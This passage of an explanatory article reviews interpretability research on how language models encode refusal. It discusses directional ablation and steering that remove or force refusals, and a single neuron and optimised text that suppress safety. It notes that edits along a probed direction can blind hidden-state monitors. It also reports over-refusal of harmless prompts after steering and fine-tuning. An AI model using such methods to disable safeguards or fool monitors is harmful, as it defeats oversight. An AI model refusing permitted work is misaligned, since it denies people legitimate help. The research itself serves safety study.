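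Lindsey argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read hidden states, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems in future. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also urges caution about the alternatives, describing many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

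Edits to hidden states could interfere with a monitor. If a probe detects danger by measuring the hidden state's component along a direction r, and directional ablation has already set that component to zero, the probe will give the same reading for every prompt.

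## What the edits show about where behaviours are encoded

A monitor can detect danger by reading a direction in the model's internal representations, and an edit along the same direction can remove refusal. These two results depend on different facts about the model, and neither is enough on its own to show that the behaviour is encoded in that direction.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
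|---|---|---|
| Reading | The hidden states at a place predict the behaviour | A classifier trained on those states makes accurate predictions |
| Control | Changing the hidden states there changes the behaviour | An edit has the intended effect |
| Storage | The model itself relies on that place to produce the behaviour | Equally good edits elsewhere fail, and the unedited model uses the place |

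Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, give an example in which a model's hidden states distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model often fails to refuse the harmful ones. They translated 385 harmful requests and 385 harmless ones into 17 languages. Llama-3.1 8B complied with about 8% of the harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Spanish, and with over 70% in languages with less training data, such as Swahili and Zulu. Yet for all but the rarest languages, a classifier using the hidden states scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 85% of the time.

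Ifebi and colleagues explain this with a threshold that the component along the refusal direction must reach before the model refuses. In many languages the component falls short, even though the hidden states contain information about harm. They counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so some of the answers counted as compliance may have been useless. They also trained a new classifier for each language, and these classifiers could pick up differences that the model's refusal mechanism doesn't use.

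### Successful edits in the wrong place

Being able to control a behaviour by editing a representation is stronger evidence that the behaviour is encoded there than being able to read it from the representation, but neither establishes that it is stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the connection between locating a fact and editing it, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, output correctly.

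To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model predicts "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original MLP states at a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = (restored probability − noised probability) / (original probability − noised probability)

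If restoring some layers raises the probability to 0.462, the effect is 0.5, and those layers seem to carry much of the information.

Next, Hase and colleagues used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one at each of nine layers. If edits worked best where the model stored the fact, larger tracing effects should have predicted more successful edits. At the layer ROME normally uses, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variation in success, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%.

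The second figure probably depends heavily on the last layer, because editing achieved over 96% of the possible change at every other layer tested, which left little variation to explain. The important result is that the edits worked at almost every layer tested, regardless of which layers seemed to store the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. They repeated a well-known experiment on Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model with 1,024 attention heads, the units within its attention blocks. They used a classifier to pick the 16 heads that best separated true from false answers. Adding steering vectors at those heads made the model more truthful, while adding them at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, so the model seemed to encode truthfulness in the chosen heads.

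Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as one that could use every head, but so did many of the edits at random heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time. Five were enough on their own, although none of the five separated true answers from false ones well. The chosen heads had looked special partly because the steering vectors came from the same statistics used to choose them.

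Experiments on refusal usually use a random direction as the control. When Shi and colleagues ablated one in GLM-5.3-Flash, the model kept refusing. This shows that the refusal direction has an effect most directions lack, but a search could still find other directions whose ablation stops the model from refusing.

### How an edit can create a new pathway

An edit can also succeed through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a toy network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

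hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 5. Swapping in the third unit's value from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping in the component along the diagonal between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from the same run gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit hasn't changed, because the edit has used variation in the first unit to switch on the second.

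Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply the recipient's name at the end of sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives the other something. Swapping one direction inside an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Swapping the entire MLP state slightly increased the preference, so the information was probably not stored there. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with its reduction falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the model now tends to prefer the wrong name.

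Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that even the third unit of the toy network would fail the test. Changes such as (0, −1, 2) also leave the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's own direction counts as disconnected, and removing that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They add that the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's actual choice of name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues consider the shift in preference meaningful because several components normally contribute to the choice.

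The reply shows that the test can reject a correct direction. The underlying difficulty remains, because no input to the toy network gives the second unit a value of 2. An edit that works by creating such states shows what the network could do, which may differ from what it normally does.

The refusal direction has better support than that. It lies in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer misleading results, and the activations' component along it also varies in unedited models. Yu and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts reduce this component and that restoring it weakens the attacks. Models therefore seem to use this direction, but they might also use others.

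### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that had the desired effects on refusal, instead of computing one by averaging hidden states. In seven Gemma 2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, the directions they found controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means and did less damage elsewhere. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Qwen2.5 14B's TruthfulQA score from 70.8% to 63.3%, while ablating the new direction lowered it only to 67.9%. Across the seven models, the average loss was 40% smaller with the new directions. Some of the harm to truthfulness therefore comes from how researchers estimate the refusal direction, rather than from removing refusal itself.

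Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of effective directions. A cone contains every sum of non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular vectors. If the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0), which would push towards refusal along one vector and away from it along the other. In all the models tested, they found cones with up to five dimensions in which the directions influence refusal. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added, but more slowly in larger models.

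A cone with several perpendicular vectors doesn't necessarily mean several mechanisms, because ablating one direction can change the state along another in later layers. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 1) and a later layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (3, 4). If someone ablates the first coordinate before that layer, the state becomes (0, 1) and the layer leaves it unchanged. The second coordinate ends at 1 instead of 4, even though the edit was perpendicular to it.

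Wollschläger and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition. They call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one does not change the other's cosine similarity with the hidden states at any layer. They found several refusal directions that approximately meet this condition, each less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more had a greater effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce this gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions affect different parts of the refusal process.

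The method has the weakness Wang and Veitch describe, because a direction trained for its effect could open a pathway the model doesn't normally use. As a check, Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text alone can suppress one of the independent directions, after which the model complied with 36% of harmful requests. But they optimised the text to do this, so ordinary prompts may never have the same effect.

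### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The difference in means is also ambiguous because safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes the representation of harm with the decision to refuse. Researchers can distinguish them only in cases where a model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. The harmfulness direction appears at the end of the request, and the refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. This offers another explanation for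 why Gemma called yoga dangerous after Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction. The edit caused a refusal, and Gemma may then have produced a reason to fit it.

Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal representation of harmfulness. They used that representation to build a detector that performed at least as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to classify unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and describes a fine-tuning method that couples them to make models safer.

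It is less clear how much information the harmfulness direction adds to what the model's refusals already show. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, at the same false-alarm rate, monitors of this kind did no better than treating the model's own refusals as alarms. It also cites an argument that a difference in means taken at the request may partly reflect particular words instead of their meaning. The paper's result and the earlier one can both be right, because they compare the detectors with different alternatives. A separate harm signal would be most useful in a model that has lost its refusals, since they can no longer serve as alarms.

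### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some involve unsafe requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crime. Others involve requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities, or treat it as a person. One set covers harmless questions that models refuse by mistake.

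In Gemma-2 9B, the difference-in-means directions for different kinds of refusal typically had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

The researchers then added each direction to the hidden states and tested the models on 200 prompts, 100 that deserved a refusal and 100 harmless ones. They had chosen the prompts so that each model refused exactly half of each group before steering. The table gives the percentage refused after steering, first for the prompts that deserved a refusal and then for the harmless ones.

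| Source of the direction | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Requests with no definite answer | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 |
| Treating the model as a person | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Whichever direction the researchers used, steering made the models refuse about as many extra harmless prompts as harmful ones, so it did not help them tell the two apart. The choice of direction did change the wording of their responses. For example, a direction taken from prompts that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, and one taken from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

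The high numbers in the table overstate the similarity, because any two directions look alike once the model refuses everything. Joad and colleagues also varied the strength and saw a similar trade-off at intermediate strengths, although the directions unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually.

To explain the pattern, they used sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama. For each kind of refusal, they selected the ten features most often active on correctly refused prompts relative to correctly answered ones. Some of these features appeared in many kinds of refusal, but many others appeared in only one or a few and matched a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with the selected features also made the models refuse more often, while random features had much weaker effects.

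A simple calculation shows how such different directions can share a core. Suppose each of the 11 directions is the sum of a shared core vector and a vector specific to that direction, and that all 12 of these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. But each direction has a similarity of 0.71 to the core, so adding any of them also adds the core. When all 11 directions are averaged, the specific parts mostly average out, and the result has a similarity of 0.96 to the core.

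Removing a single direction stopped between 0% and 74% of refusals on a mixed set of prompts, depending on the direction and the model. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds together stopped 70% to 87%. The directions are therefore much more interchangeable for causing refusal than for removing it.

The evidence for the core is stronger in Gemma than in Llama. Llama steered with features for help with crime refused 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of the prompts it should have refused. The autoencoders also covered only the last token before the answer, so they may have captured how the model expresses a refusal but missed how it detected the problem.

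### How training changes the computation

If refusal had one natural location in a network, different kinds of safety training should all encode it there. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by training three base models in three ways. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches the model to imitate good answers. The second adds written reasoning about whether each request is safe. The third, ORPO, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT requests, some in jailbreak form, followed by the share of harmless XSTest questions refused, both in per cent.

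| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training with reasoning. The researchers measured each component's influence on refusal by swapping its output between runs on harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama, the strongest influence after SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the strongest was an MLP near the end of the network, which promoted refusal, and after ORPO the influence was spread over several MLPs. Gemma's refusals depended about equally on many components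 after SFT or ORPO, but unevenly on a few MLPs after training with reasoning. In Qwen, MLPs had the most influence under every method.

The base model and the training method therefore both affect how a model computes refusal. The comparison with ORPO is less controlled than the other comparison, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and so used a different training set of 11,179 examples instead of 20,000. The components' measured effects are also somewhat noisy. When Nguyen, Dras and Naseem ran the same Gemma model twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered.

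Steering towards refusal worked better at the layers where the refusal direction was largest than at those where swapping hidden states had shown the greatest causal effect. In Qwen after SFT, it reduced successful jailbreaks by 28.2 percentage points at the first set of layers and by 10.8 at the second. In fact editing, too, the best place to edit was not the place that mattered most in a causal test.

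Steering barely changed Gemma's MMLU accuracy but cut Llama's to between 0% and 4%. Llama had scored only 28.5% to 35.5% before steering, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but a score near zero means it had stopped giving usable answers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem conclude that no method they tried achieved all three properties they wanted: refusal spread over many components, safety separable from capability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. The first and last may inherently conflict, since a small edit has less influence on a behaviour that many components share.

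### A small switch or a shared bottleneck?

There are two ways to read this evidence, and they lead to different predictions. Safety training may add a small mechanism that switches refusal on or off, leaving the model's capabilities and knowledge of harm unchanged. Alternatively, many components may contribute to refusal, and simple edits may succeed because those contributions pass through a narrow part of the network.

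| Test | Small switch | Shared bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one refusal direction | Nearly all refusals stop | Refusals that take other routes remain |
| Remove further independent directions | Little changes | More refusals stop |
| Check moral judgement after the edit | It is intact | It may also suffer, if it shares the bottleneck |
| Repair a model that has lost its refusals | A brief repair works on many subjects | The repair works mainly on the routes it covers |

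Much evidence supports the switch reading. Most models keep nearly all their general abilities after ablation, and Zhao and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning left the judgement of harm almost unchanged. Some of the mechanisms involved also exist before safety training. Joad and colleagues cite research in which base models already refuse many requests and respond to refusal directions taken from their chat versions. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that disabling one neuron can suppress refusal, and that such neurons largely distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones even before safety training.

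Later training may also suppress a safeguard without erasing it. In the conference talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Yisen Wang discusses models that became less safe when developers trained them to reason. A simple change to the prompt restored some of their safety. Disabling neurons associated with reasoning made harmful answers much rarer, while disabling random neurons did not. Wang argues that the new skills suppress the old safeguard. His team's method, SafeReAct, trains a small LoRA adapter to realign the model's hidden states on harmful prompts, without examples of safe answers. He reports that it restored safety in reasoning, medical and financial models with little loss of ability.

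Poor reasoning could also explain the result from disabling neurons, since a model that reasons badly may be worse at writing harmful answers. A successful repair could teach the model to refuse again instead of reactivating its earlier refusals. The evidence for reactivation would be stronger if training on one kind of harm restored refusals for very different kinds, with less data than a base model needs to learn those refusals. Wang gives no figures for either comparison.

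Other results favour the bottleneck reading. Independent directions in Gemma 2 2B had a greater effect together than separately, and removing a safety direction did not stop many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. GLM-5.3-Flash still refused about half the requests on some subjects after ablation. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, the edit also made Llama-3.1 8B less accurate on moral judgements, which should not happen if the edit only removes a switch separate from the model's understanding of harm. That loss might come from an imprecise direction, as part of the loss on TruthfulQA evidently does.

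The most plausible account combines parts of each reading. Models probably learn to recognise harm largely in pretraining. Safety training then links that recognition to refusal through several routes, which vary with the model and the method but converge on a few directions shortly before the model answers. This would explain why one edit can stop most refusals without removing the model's knowledge of what is harmful, and why the remaining refusals cluster in particular subjects. It also fits the finding that backup pathways did not protect Qwen2.5 7B against ablation.
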